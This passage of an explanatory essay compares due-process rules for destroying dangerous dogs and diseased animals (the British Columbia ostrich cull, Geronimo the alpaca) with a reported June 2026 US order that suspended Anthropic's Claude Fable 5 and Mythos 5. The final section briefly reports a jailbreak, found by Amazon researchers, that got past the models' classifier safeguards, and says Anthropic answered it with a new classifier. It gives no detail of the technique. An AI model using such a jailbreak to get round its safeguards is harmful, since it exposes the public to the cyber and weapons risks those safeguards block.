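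The California Assembly Appropriations Committee warned in *AB 2574* (2026) that jury trials could be expensive because a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. The committee shelved the bill on 14 May, and LegiScan's *CA AB2574* (2026) lists no later action.

### A Florida case from bite to appeal

If a dog in Florida escapes from its yard and bites a delivery driver deeply several times, section 767.12 of the Florida Statutes requires the local animal control authority to investigate. The authority interviews the keeper if possible and requires a sworn affidavit from anyone who wants the dog classified as dangerous.

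The authority must immediately confiscate a dog that has killed a person or whose bite scores 5 or higher on the Dunbar bite scale, which runs from 1, for aggression without contact, to 6, for a fatal attack. The authority then holds the dog until the investigation, hearing and any appeal end, and the keeper pays for its board. After a milder incident, the authority may leave the dog with its keeper, who must confine it securely and may not move it elsewhere or give it away.

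The authority next makes an initial decision on whether there is "sufficient cause" to classify the dog as dangerous, and on a penalty. It notifies the keeper, who has seven days to request a hearing before the decision becomes final. The hearing takes place five to 21 days after the request. The section specifies no standard of proof and leaves local governments to write the hearing procedures, so the proof required could vary by county.

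If the authority confirms the classification after the hearing, the keeper can appeal the finding, the penalty or both to the circuit court. Officials may not kill the dog "while an appeal is pending". New York also makes officials wait out the 30 days in which the keeper can file an appeal, unless the keeper waives the right to do so.

Even if the finding stands, the dog in this example may live. After a severe injury, the authority "may" have the dog destroyed, based on the nature and circumstances of the injury and the likelihood of a future threat. Until Florida introduced this discretion in 2016, it required the destruction of any dog that severely injured a person, even on its first attack. English courts once had a similar duty to order the death of every banned dog whose keeper was convicted.

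The reform kept automatic destruction in some cases. If a dog kills a person, the authority must notify the keeper, hold the dog for ten business days, and then destroy it unless the keeper contests the case. The same applies if a dog already classified as dangerous bites a person or domestic animal without provocation. A minor second bite can therefore lead to mandatory destruction when a severe first bite would not.

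### Provocation and other defences

A bite alone does not make a dog dangerous in any of these states. All five excuse a dog that the victim was tormenting or that was defending its keeper from an attack. All but Ohio also excuse an attack on someone who was trespassing or committing a crime on the keeper's property. New York and Virginia make allowance for a dog that was in pain or that the victim had repeatedly abused in the past, and New York treats animal behaviourists' testimony as relevant to whether the dog's behaviour was justified. California exempts working dogs that injure an animal of the kind they hunt or herd. Ohio does not count harm from a playful dog.

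These defences are hard to judge because often nobody saw how the incident began. In *Downey v. Pierce County* (2011), a woman in Washington State had let her small dog, Kayla, out and turned her back. She heard a bark or a yip, then saw a larger dog running with Kayla in its mouth. Kayla was so badly injured that she had to be put down. More than four months later, an officer declared a neighbour's dog, Blizzard, dangerous. The county's definition required the attack to be unprovoked, and the Washington Court of Appeals ruled that the county had to prove this. The court threw out the declaration because the only witness had not seen the attack begin, which left the county unable to prove that it was unprovoked. If the rule had required the keeper to prove provocation, the same lack of evidence would have counted against Blizzard.

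### What the keeper must do after a finding

In Florida, the keeper of a dog that has been found dangerous but not put down must register it every year. To do so, the keeper must show that the dog has been vaccinated against rabies, microchipped and neutered, and that the keeper has a secure enclosure, warning signs at every entrance and at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Outside the enclosure, the dog must wear a muzzle and be on a lead or chain held by a competent person. The keeper must tell the authority immediately if the dog gets loose, bites, dies, changes address or goes to someone else. A new owner takes on the same duties, even in another part of the state.

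Virginia's list of obligations, in *Obligations of officer and owner following dangerous dog finding*, is similar, but it adds a tag that identifies the dog as dangerous and a duty to report any lawsuit over an attack. The owner must also renew the proof of insurance every year for as long as they own the dog. Neither state has an equivalent of California's rule removing dogs from its list after three years, so a single incident can restrict a dog for life.

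The insurance requirement gives a private company a reason to assess the dog and its keeper, although a minimum of $100,000 may be much less than the cost of a serious injury. Without the duty to report a transfer, a keeper could escape the restrictions by selling the dog or giving it away.

### What the US Constitution requires

The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. American law treats a dog as property, so the keeper holds the right to a hearing.

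In 1897, the US Supreme Court considered property in dogs a weak right. Sentell v. New Orleans and Carrollton Railroad Company concerned a valuable Newfoundland that a streetcar had run over. Louisiana allowed owners to claim for a dead dog only if they had listed it for tax, and Sentell had not. The Court upheld the law, calling property in dogs "imperfect or qualified", and added that legislatures could have dogs destroyed where they thought it necessary to protect citizens. States still have that power, but courts now usually require that the keeper get a hearing first. Officials may still kill animals without a prior hearing to stop some diseases.

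To decide how much procedure is enough, American courts often use a test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. A court weighs three factors:

1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk that the current procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help.
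3. The government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguard.

In Downey, the Washington court applied this test to a dangerous-dog case. The keeper could lose an irreplaceable pet or have to pay heavily to keep it, and could later be prosecuted for breaking the restrictions. The risk of a mistake was high until officials heard the keeper's side. The court had to weigh these concerns against public safety and the expense of hearings. These factors do not rule out seizing a dog before a hearing, because leaving it loose could be dangerous and officials can return it, but they weigh much more heavily against killing it before one.

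In *Phillips v. San Luis Obispo County Department of Animal Regulation* (1986), the county had seized Missy, a black Labrador that had repeatedly bitten children, and ordered her destroyed. Sullivan and Tischler (1986) argued in *Phillips v. Director of the Department of Animal Regulation* that the county first had to hold an administrative hearing. The California Court of Appeal spared Missy and ruled against an ordinance that let the county destroy a dog without giving its owner notice and a hearing.

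*State v. Cowan* (2004) extended the right to a hearing to the decision to label a dog vicious. In October 2001, a man in Portage County, Ohio, told a deputy dog warden that Janice Cowan's dogs had attacked his wife. The deputy decided that the dogs were vicious and went to tell Cowan that she had to confine them in a particular way. Cowan had no way to appeal that decision. After twice finding the dogs improperly restrained, the deputy filed charges against her, and a jury convicted her. The authorities took all three of her dogs, only two of which had been involved in the attack, and reportedly destroyed them.

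The Ohio Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the law violated due process. Cowan could dispute the label only by defying the restrictions and standing trial, and the majority thought it "inherently unfair" to make her risk jail for a chance to be heard. Chief Justice Moyer, in dissent, replied that the deputy's label had no legal effect. He argued that the statute itself imposed the duties on anyone with a vicious dog, just as a driver is breaking the speed limit before any police officer says so.

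Moyer may have been right about the wording of the statute, but the prosecution treated the label as more than an opinion. It told jurors more than once that the warden had settled the question before the trial. Cowan therefore had no real chance to contest the label even at her trial. Ohio's legislature later created a hearing on the label in *Hearings for dog designation* (2012), which the 2026 law replaced.

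A hearing is of little use if the agency has to prove almost nothing. In *Mansour v. King County* (2006), a dog named Maxine had picked up a neighbour's cat in her mouth, and the cat's owners later had it put down because of its injuries. The county told Peter Mansour to remove Maxine from the county within 48 hours or lose her. He appealed to a county board, which refused his request to summon witnesses and obtain veterinary records. The board upheld the order without identifying a standard of proof, and a judge ruled that the county needed to show only that it had not acted arbitrarily.

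The Washington Court of Appeals reversed that ruling. It held that the county had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence both the violation and the need for its chosen remedy. The county also had to tell Mansour in advance what it would need to prove, and he had a right to subpoena witnesses and records. The court added that a later appeal "cannot cure an inadequate standard of proof", because reviewing judges largely accept the first decision-maker's factual findings.

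Mansour had asked for a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence, comparing the loss of a pet to the loss of a child. The court refused, noting that even a parent can lose custody on a preponderance in some proceedings. But it also relied on Mansour's ability to keep Maxine by moving out of the county, which leaves room to argue for a higher standard when an agency seeks to kill a dog.

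In Downey the court applied the same minimum to a declaration that only imposed restrictions. Pierce County's ordinance required "sufficient evidence", which the court said was a test for reviewing someone else's decision, not a standard of proof. Probable cause could justify an initial seizure, but not the permanent loss of property. The court also struck down the fees of $250 and $500 that Heidi Downey had paid to get a proper hearing. The Pierce County Code now requires a preponderance of the evidence and a fresh hearing. Florida's "sufficient cause" may have the same weakness as the old ordinance, unless local rules supply a standard. The Washington ruling does not bind Florida's courts, however.

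### Seizing first and holding a hearing soon afterwards

In Barry v. Barchi (1979), the US Supreme Court considered when a racehorse trainer facing suspension should get a hearing. New York officials had suspended Barchi's licence for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. State rules presumed the trainer was responsible. Barchi said he was innocent and argued that officials should have heard him before suspending him.

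The Court disagreed. The test gave officials good reason to suspect Barchi, and the state had a strong interest in honest racing, but the Court held that he was entitled to a prompt hearing after the suspension began, one that would finish "without appreciable delay". New York law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days afterwards to decide, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone considered whether he deserved it.

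Barchi's case concerned a person's licence to work, so it does not set a deadline for dog hearings. Its reasoning still applies to dogs, because a quick seizure on limited evidence is easier to justify if someone will test that evidence soon. State dog laws generally follow this pattern of quick seizure and early review.

| State | When officials hold the dog before a decision | First hearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
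| California | They may, with probable cause to believe that it is an immediate threat | 5 to 10 working days after notice to the keeper |
| New York | They must, if a judge finds probable cause to believe that it is dangerous | Within 5 days |
| Ohio | They must, if it killed or seriously injured someone or is unsafe at home | Within 10 days of the request or petition |
| Virginia | They must if they allege that it is vicious, and may if they allege that it is dangerous | Normally within 30 days of the summons |
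| Florida | They must after a death or a very severe bite, and may otherwise | 5 to 21 days after the keeper's request |

The English act sets no comparable deadline, and seized dogs in England can spend months in kennels. American law also gives some keepers more protection from custody costs. In Ohio, a keeper owes nothing for the dog's custody if the court rejects the designation. In California, a keeper pays for an emergency seizure only if the court later finds the dog potentially dangerous or vicious.

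Appeals can still take a long time despite these deadlines. Opponents of AB 793 warned that if officials had to wait for every possible appeal, cases could last years while the dogs suffered in kennels. California's existing law reduces that risk by also applying its short timetable to the appeal, in which the case is heard afresh. Virginia normally requires a court to hear an appeal within 30 days.

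## Killing livestock to stop disease: the British Columbia ostriches and Geronimo the alpaca

Dog law mostly requires officials to show what a particular dog has done. Disease-control law lets officials kill an animal that has hurt nobody and may be healthy, because it might be infected or has been near another animal that might be. An infection can spread through a flock in the time it takes to arrange a hearing, and infected animals do not always look ill. Governments therefore accept that they will kill some healthy animals, and they usually pay the owner afterwards instead of holding a hearing first. This is probably the closest parallel in animal law to an order against an AI model that has not yet harmed anyone.

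The owners of an ostrich farm in British Columbia fought an order to kill their birds and lost after ten months. The owner of Geronimo, an alpaca in England, lost a similar fight after four years.

### Suspicion or contact is enough

Section 48 of the Government of Canada's *Health of Animals Act* (1990) allows the agriculture minister to destroy an animal, or make its owner destroy it, if the animal has a disease or the minister suspects that it does. The minister can also order the death of a healthy animal that has been in contact with or close to one that had, or may have had, the disease. The minister may order treatment instead if it would stop the disease from spreading.

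The Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses this power on the minister's behalf. It follows a policy called stamping out for highly pathogenic avian influenza, the dangerous form of bird flu. Once a laboratory confirms the H5 type of the virus on a farm, inspectors must order the destruction of every susceptible animal in the same "epidemiological unit", a group whose members are equally likely to have been exposed. This is a type rule, like the English ban on certain dogs, but it defines the type by exposure rather than appearance. An owner can ask the agency's Exemption Committee to spare animals that live separately enough to form their own unit and that meet certain other criteria.

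Canadian judges accepted this kind of blanket policy in the 1990s. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025) relies on three of their rulings, one of which upheld a minister's "very low level of risk tolerance". The suspicion must have reasonable support in the evidence, which is one of the lowest standards of proof. Officials can kill a whole flock without separate evidence about each bird if one tests positive and the others have lived alongside it.

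### Forty-one minutes

Universal Ostrich Farms kept about 450 ostriches in outdoor pens near the village of Edgewood. The land has a pond that wild ducks visit, sometimes hundreds at a time. In December 2024, ostriches began falling ill within a week of many ducks landing there, and 25 to 30 died over three weeks. The farm did not report the deaths, although Canadian law requires owners to report suspected bird flu. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency found out from an anonymous caller on 28 December and put the farm under quarantine.

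Inspectors took samples from two carcasses on 30 December. The samples tested positive the next day, and 41 minutes later an inspector ordered the farm to dispose of every ostrich by 1 February. Further testing on 3 January identified the strain as H5N1.

The inspector had nothing left to decide in those 41 minutes, because the policy required the order after a single positive result. The order gave the farm a month to comply. Only the Exemption Committee considered these particular birds, and it turned down the farm's request on 10 January.

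According to the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment, the committee considered killing only some of the flock after more testing. It consulted the agency's science, policy and international staff and decided that the risk was too great. Bird flu kills a smaller share of ostriches than of chickens or turkeys. The farm saw this as a reason to spare the birds, but the agency considered it a danger because an ostrich that survives can look well while it spreads the virus.

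The committee also considered trade, so part of the case for killing the ostriches did not depend on whether any one bird was ill. Under international standards, a country that kills infected flocks can regain disease-free status after 28 days, while one that lets infected birds live must wait at least 12 months after the last detection. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2025) valued the poultry exports that depend on such rules at C$1.75 billion.

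The farm says the last of 69 deaths was on 15 January. Later that month it asked the agency to test the surviving birds, and the agency refused.

### Why the courts ignored the flock's recovery

The farm could challenge the order only by judicial review, which left the agency to decide the facts. The Federal Court dismissed its case on 13 May 2025. The farm then asked the Federal Court of Appeal to admit evidence that the flock had been healthy since January.

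The appeal judges refused to consider the newer evidence. In judicial review, a court normally considers only the evidence that officials had when they decided, and the agency had decided in December and January. One exception is a review of whether somebody should still be on a no-fly list, where a court may use current evidence because the restriction continues from day to day. The judges did not think that an order to kill a flock needed the same constant reconsideration. They pointed out that the ostriches would have died months earlier if courts had not granted stays, and said that the farm could not use the extra time to reopen the decision.

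The judges also remarked that the farm's evidence was not "independent scientific proof". The farm had tried to get such proof, but in June one of the court's judges, Roussel (2025), in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency*, refused to let it have the birds tested and refused to suspend the agency's ban on outside testing, which left the farm with little evidence beyond its owners' word.

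The appeal judges said the farm should ask the agency or the minister if it wanted the new evidence considered. Three weeks later one of those judges, Heckman (2025), in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency*, found that the farm had shown no legal right to have either of them reconsider. The act does not provide for reconsideration, and the earlier judgment had not created a right to it.

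The worst flaw in the procedure is that the order rested on the state of the flock at the end of 2024, and nobody had a duty to check whether the reasons for it still applied when marksmen arrived in November 2025. The agency argued that testing could not settle the matter, because an ostrich's immunity may last only two to six months, so a healthy bird could catch the virus again, and the ground was probably contaminated. This is a good argument against sparing the flock on the basis of a negative test alone, but it does not justify refusing to test, because an official could have weighed the results together with those other risks.

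The Court of Appeal applied the ordinary test of reasonableness to the stamping-out policy. It rejected some judges' view that courts could overturn a government policy only for faults such as bad faith, which would have given the agency more protection. *The Gravitational Force of Vavilov*, on the law blog Administrative Law Matters, describes this as probably good news for people who challenge policies in future. It did not change the outcome for the ostriches, because the act gives the minister so much discretion and the agency had plenty of evidence for its approach. The judges also repeated that courts must not reweigh scientific evidence and can step in only if officials ignored or fundamentally misunderstood it.

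### The stays

A Canadian court uses a three-part test to decide whether to pause an order. The person asking must show that:

1. the case raises a serious issue;
2. they will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, meaning harm that money cannot put right;
3. the "balance of convenience" is in their favour, meaning that refusing the stay would do more harm than granting it, counting harm to the public.

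The farm had to keep returning to court and satisfy all three parts each time, whereas an English dog owner's appeal automatically keeps the dog alive.

| Date in 2025 | Who decided | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February | Federal Court | Stay until it had decided the farm's case |
| 20 June | One appeal judge | Stay until the appeal, with a fast hearing |
| 6 September | A second appeal judge | Stay for a few days, to allow full written argument |
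| 12 September | The second appeal judge | No further stay |
| 24 September | One Supreme Court judge | Stay until the court decided whether to take the case |
| 6 November | Supreme Court | No further stay and no appeal |

In June, Roussel found the first part of the test easy to meet, since an appeal usually raises a serious issue unless it is frivolous. On irreparable harm, she noted that the law capped compensation at C$3,000 a bird, while the farm put the average price at about C$7,500. A loss that the law prevents an owner from recovering counts as irreparable. Killing the birds would also leave the court nothing to decide on appeal. The balance of convenience was closer, because delay could spread disease and damage trade, but the farm had a right to a meaningful appeal. Roussel addressed both concerns by granting the stay and ordering a hearing in July.

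In September, Heckman agreed that the farm would suffer irreparable harm, but he ruled against it on the other two parts of the test. The farm now wanted to appeal to the Supreme Court, which chooses cases for their public importance, and he did not think the farm could reasonably argue that any of its questions were important enough. The farm had also already received the appeal that Roussel had protected.

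The farm started at a disadvantage on the balance of convenience, because Canadian judges nearly always assume that the public will suffer if a stay stops an agency from doing its job of protecting it. Heckman examined the evidence of harm anyway. Government scientists had found the farm's strain to be among the most virulent of its type that their laboratory had tested in mice, and a related infection had put a poultry worker in Ohio in hospital. The autumn migration was bringing more wild birds through the farm. The outbreak had also kept British Columbia from regaining disease-free status, which blocked some of the province's exports.

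The farm replied that eight months of quarantine had passed without a death or a sign of illness, and promised to keep the same measures. The agency disputed how well those measures had worked. It had already issued penalties of C$20,000 for failing to report the outbreak and breaking quarantine. It also submitted evidence that wild birds still mixed with the ostriches, and that the owners had told inspectors this contact could make the flock more resilient.

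The agency could not have had recent samples of its own to support its view that the ground was still contaminated in September, because its staff had stayed away since 26 February over safety concerns about protesters. But the virus can survive for months in cold, wet ground, and the farm had promised nothing that would have kept the wild birds out, so Heckman was probably right that the existing quarantine was not good enough.

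He did not consider a tighter one, but the Supreme Court soon imposed it. The agency had obtained a search warrant on 3 September, according to the BC RCMP (2025), whose officers accompanied its staff, and it moved onto the farm on 22 September. Two days later, Justice O'Bonsawin ordered a temporary stay. She also gave the agency custody of the birds and told the farm not to interfere, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency*. Administrative Law Matters' *Staying the Ostrich Cull* points out that she had not decided whether the farm met the three-part test. She was only keeping the birds alive until the court could consider the matter.

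Official custody seems a better interim restraint than leaving the birds with owners the agency did not trust. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2025) had its vets oversee the flock and ordered feed from the farm's usual supplier. If a court had ordered custody in February, the farm could have appealed with less risk to other birds, although the government would have had to look after several hundred ostriches for most of a year.

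On 6 November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency announced that it would complete the cull. A Global News (2025) camera operator heard the first gunshots at about six that evening, and by the next morning the whole flock was dead. CKOM, a radio station, reported that the agency buried 314 carcasses in a landfill. The farm remained under quarantine because it had to be cleaned and disinfected before it could operate again.

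### Geronimo

The government believed that Geronimo had bovine tuberculosis, a slow bacterial disease that mainly affects cattle but can spread to other animals and to people. His owner, Helen Macdonald, disputed that he had ever been infected, whereas nobody seriously disputed that the ostrich farm had had bird flu.

Crimeline's *R (on the application of MacDonald) v Secretary of State*, a summary of the 2019 judgment, describes the tuberculosis tests on Geronimo, an alpaca that Macdonald imported from New Zealand in August 2017. Before leaving New Zealand, Geronimo had twice tested negative on skin tests, in which a vet injects tuberculin, an extract of tuberculosis bacteria, and looks for a reaction. In England, Macdonald entered him in a voluntary testing scheme, and on 21 August the alpaca tested positive on Enferplex, a blood test for antibodies to the bacteria. The government restricted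 his movements and gave notice that it intended to slaughter him.

Macdonald asked for a retest. Officials agreed but insisted on another skin test before two different blood tests. The skin test injects tuberculin, which makes an infected animal produce more antibodies. Injecting it shortly before a blood test, known as priming, helps the blood test catch infections it would otherwise miss. Geronimo tested negative on the skin test and one blood test but positive on the other, a version of Enferplex. The government issued a second slaughter notice in December 2017.

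Macdonald argued that the priming had caused the positive results. Geronimo had received three injections of tuberculin in 14 months, and Macdonald's expert said there was too little evidence to rule out that such injections raise antibodies in a healthy alpaca. A vet at the firm that developed Enferplex also advised caution. The government's vets replied that the original test wrongly flagged only about 0.34% of healthy animals, and that an infected alpaca can look well for years. The government's own scientific adviser accepted that there was little evidence on repeated priming.

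Macdonald then asked officials for a test without priming, and for a test of a blood sample taken from Geronimo before his last injection. The minister refused both requests because he considered further tests futile after two positive results.

English law gave the minister a power much like Canada's. Section 32 of the Animal Health Act 1981 covers animals that have certain diseases or that officials suspect of having them. In 2019, Mr Justice Murray therefore decided only whether the minister had acted rationally, not whether Geronimo was infected. *High Court Rejects Claim Over Alpaca Bovine Tuberculosis Tests* (2019), a note from FTB Chambers, where the government's barrister practised, quotes the judge calling the minister "the expert decision-maker, entrusted by Parliament to control diseases in animals". Macdonald's expert had shown that the science was uncertain, but Macdonald needed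 to show that no rational minister could have relied on it.

The result depends on which side has to resolve the uncertainty. In the Washington case about the dog Blizzard, the county lost because it had to prove that the attack was unprovoked, and nobody could establish how the fight began. Geronimo's owner lost even though nobody could establish whether priming had distorted the alpaca's test results.

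Macdonald still refused to have Geronimo killed. The government obtained a warrant to enter her farm in Gloucestershire, valid for 30 days from 5 August 2021. Thousands of people signed petitions to save him. Later that month Mrs Justice Stacey refused to reopen the case or halt the killing, because she saw no prospect that Macdonald would succeed. On 31 August, officials arrived with a police escort, took him away and killed him.

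The environment department announced that its first post-mortem examination had found "TB-like lesions". Vets advising Macdonald disputed that the lesions pointed to bovine tuberculosis. Laboratory staff then tried for about three months to grow the bacteria from Geronimo's tissue and failed, so the government never confirmed the infection for which it had killed him. This does not prove that he was healthy, because the bacteria are hard to grow, especially from an early infection.

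### How much a positive test proves

Both sides in Geronimo's case could cite real figures because the accuracy of a test does not, by itself, determine how likely a positive animal is to be infected. Sensitivity is the share of infected animals that test positive. Specificity is the share of healthy animals that test negative. The chance that a positive animal is infected also depends on how common the infection was among such animals to begin with:

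chance = (sensitivity × share infected) ÷ [(sensitivity × share infected) + (1 − specificity) × share healthy]

Suppose a vet gives 10,000 animals a test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. These figures are invented and do not come from any test on Geronimo.

| | If 1% are infected | If 30% are infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected animals that test positive | 70 of 100 | 2,100 of 3,000 |
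| Healthy animals that test positive | 99 of 9,900 | 70 of 7,000 |
| Chance that a positive animal is infected | 70 of 169, about 41% | 2,100 of 2,170, about 97% |

On the ostrich farm, where dozens of birds had died after contact with wild ducks, a positive result was very likely to be right. Geronimo had no symptoms and came from a farm with no known tuberculosis, so he was much less likely to be infected before he was tested. The government argued that a positive result was still strong evidence, but that depends on how low the starting probability was. If the false positive rate is 0.34%, as the government said, and the sensitivity is again assumed to be 70%, an animal that tests positive has about a 68% chance of being infected when one in a hundred such animals is infected, but only about 17% when one in a thousand is. Tests for dangerous AI models are similarly hard to interpret because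 nobody knows how common the danger is.

How much a second positive test adds depends on what causes the false positives. If they happen at random and the vet retests the 169 positive animals in the first column, about 49 infected animals and one healthy animal will test positive again. An animal that tests positive twice then has a 98% chance of being infected, up from 41% after one positive. But if each false positive comes from something lasting in the animal's blood, such as antibodies to a harmless relative of the bacteria, the same healthy animals will test positive again, and the second result will add almost nothing.

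Geronimo's two positives came from versions of the Enferplex test, and both followed an injection of tuberculin. If priming by the tuberculin had caused the first, it could easily have caused the second, so together they were weaker evidence than positives from two unrelated tests would have been. His negative results deserved some weight, but not much, because skin tests miss many infected alpacas.

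A different kind of test can provide much more information. If an animal with a 41% chance of infection tests negative on an unrelated test of the same quality, its chance falls to about 18%. Murray rightly accepted the government's argument that a negative result without priming would not have cleared Geronimo, since such a test misses more infections. But if Geronimo's blood from before his last injection had tested positive, Macdonald could no longer have blamed that injection. The test would have been a small burden compared with four years of dispute, and the minister should have allowed it.

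### Who pays for a mistake

When the law requires only suspicion of infection, officials can lawfully kill an animal that turns out to be healthy. The owner's remedy is usually compensation, whether or not the animal was infected.

In Canada, the minister may pay an owner the animal's market value, minus the value of the carcass, up to a maximum. The Government of Canada's *Compensation for Destroyed Animals and Things Regulations* (2000) set that maximum at C$3,000 for an ostrich. The agency buried 314 birds, which the farm valued at about C$2.4 million and for which it could receive at most C$942,000. It might get less, because the minister can withhold compensation from an owner who has broken the act in relation to the animals. An owner who thinks the payment unreasonable can appeal to an official called the Assessor, whose decision is final, but the act provides no such appeal against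 the killing.

The Western Producer, a Canadian farming newspaper, describes compensation as a way to encourage owners to report disease early and cooperate with officials. Low limits weaken that incentive, because a farmer who expects to lose more than half the value of a flock has a reason not to report the first deaths. They can also delay the killing. Roussel relied on the gap between the maximum compensation and the market price when she found irreparable harm. If the government had offered the full market price, the farm would have had a weaker case for a stay, although killing the birds would still have made its appeal pointless.

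Sometimes officials learn afterwards that the animals were healthy. In 2003, they destroyed Mel McCrae's herd of 247 Black Angus cattle in Saskatchewan after tracing a cow with mad cow disease to his farm. The herd later tested negative. The Western Producer reported that McCrae could receive no more than C$2,500 an animal, although he said many of the better bulls sold for C$5,000 to C$8,000. The maximum is now C$10,000, or C$16,500 for registered cattle, but an owner still gets nothing extra if the animals turn out to be healthy. The act also protects officials who acted in good faith, and it protects the government from claims for losses caused by complying with the act.

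The 2017 English order that governed Geronimo's slaughter also provides compensation for alpacas and other non-bovine animals killed because of tuberculosis. Compensation was of little use to Macdonald, who wanted to keep Geronimo.

American courts once gave owners a stronger remedy. In Miller v. Horton, decided in Massachusetts in 1891, state commissioners had ordered a horse killed because they believed it had glanders, a contagious and often fatal disease. Members of a town's board of health carried out the order. The owner sued them, and the trial judge found that the horse had not had glanders. The state's highest court, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, held the board members personally liable despite the order. Holmes read the statute as allowing them to kill only horses that were actually infected. The owner had received no hearing before the horse was killed, so he could still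 prove afterwards that the commissioners were wrong.

Making inspectors personally liable goes too far, because an inspector who might have to pay for every mistake may wait to act until the disease has spread. Owners could still have a right to a hearing afterwards, with the government paying for any mistakes.

The US Supreme Court endorsed that right in North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908). City inspectors had decided that 47 barrels of poultry were rotten and demanded that the warehouse company hand them over to be destroyed. When the company refused, the city stopped deliveries in and out of the warehouse. The company argued that the city had to hold a hearing first. The Court disagreed, because food that is unfit to eat endangers the public and the city could reasonably decide not to wait. However, it held that the owner could sue afterward, and that the officials would then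 have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit.

Rules on official immunity have since made such suits much harder to win. But the Court's approach let officials act at once and still gave the owner a trial on the facts. The ostrich farm and Macdonald spent far longer in court before their animals died, and no judge ever decided whether the surviving ostriches or Geronimo were infected.

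## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. As with Geronimo the alpaca, officials acted on a suspected danger and disclosed no actual injury. Congress has passed no law on halting AI models, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a private letter under an export-control law. The suspension ended on 1 July.

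### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Perez explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, checked each exchange with Fable 5 and sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

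On Thursday 11 June, Amazon contacted the government after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

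Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm Eastern time, according to a source at the company, the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". The models were still running when the deadline passed. The call apparently had no legal order behind it, because Lutnick's letter arrived only at 5:21pm. The letter took effect immediately, and by about 10pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

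Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

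Lutnick apparently wanted this outcome. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising that the models would have to be taken offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Lutnick had acted at President Trump's direction. The government thus cut off American users without having to give a legal reason for it.

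### The return in stages

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, disagreed and asked for further fixes.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Rozenshtein (2026) had warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

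| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Selected partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved organisations, with talks about adding more | The public |

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could choose who used Mythos 5, whereas a public release of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards working against anyone in the world.

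Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced future models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

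*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. This resembles an English contingent destruction order, which spares a dog as long as its owner meets conditions such as muzzling it, although an official can check whether a dog is muzzled much more easily than whether a company is cooperating.

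### A private letter under export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually sets these requirements in published rules. It can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports, using what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, sometimes before publishing a broader rule. A letter is quick because the department doesn't have to publish a draft and wait for comments.

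Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before.

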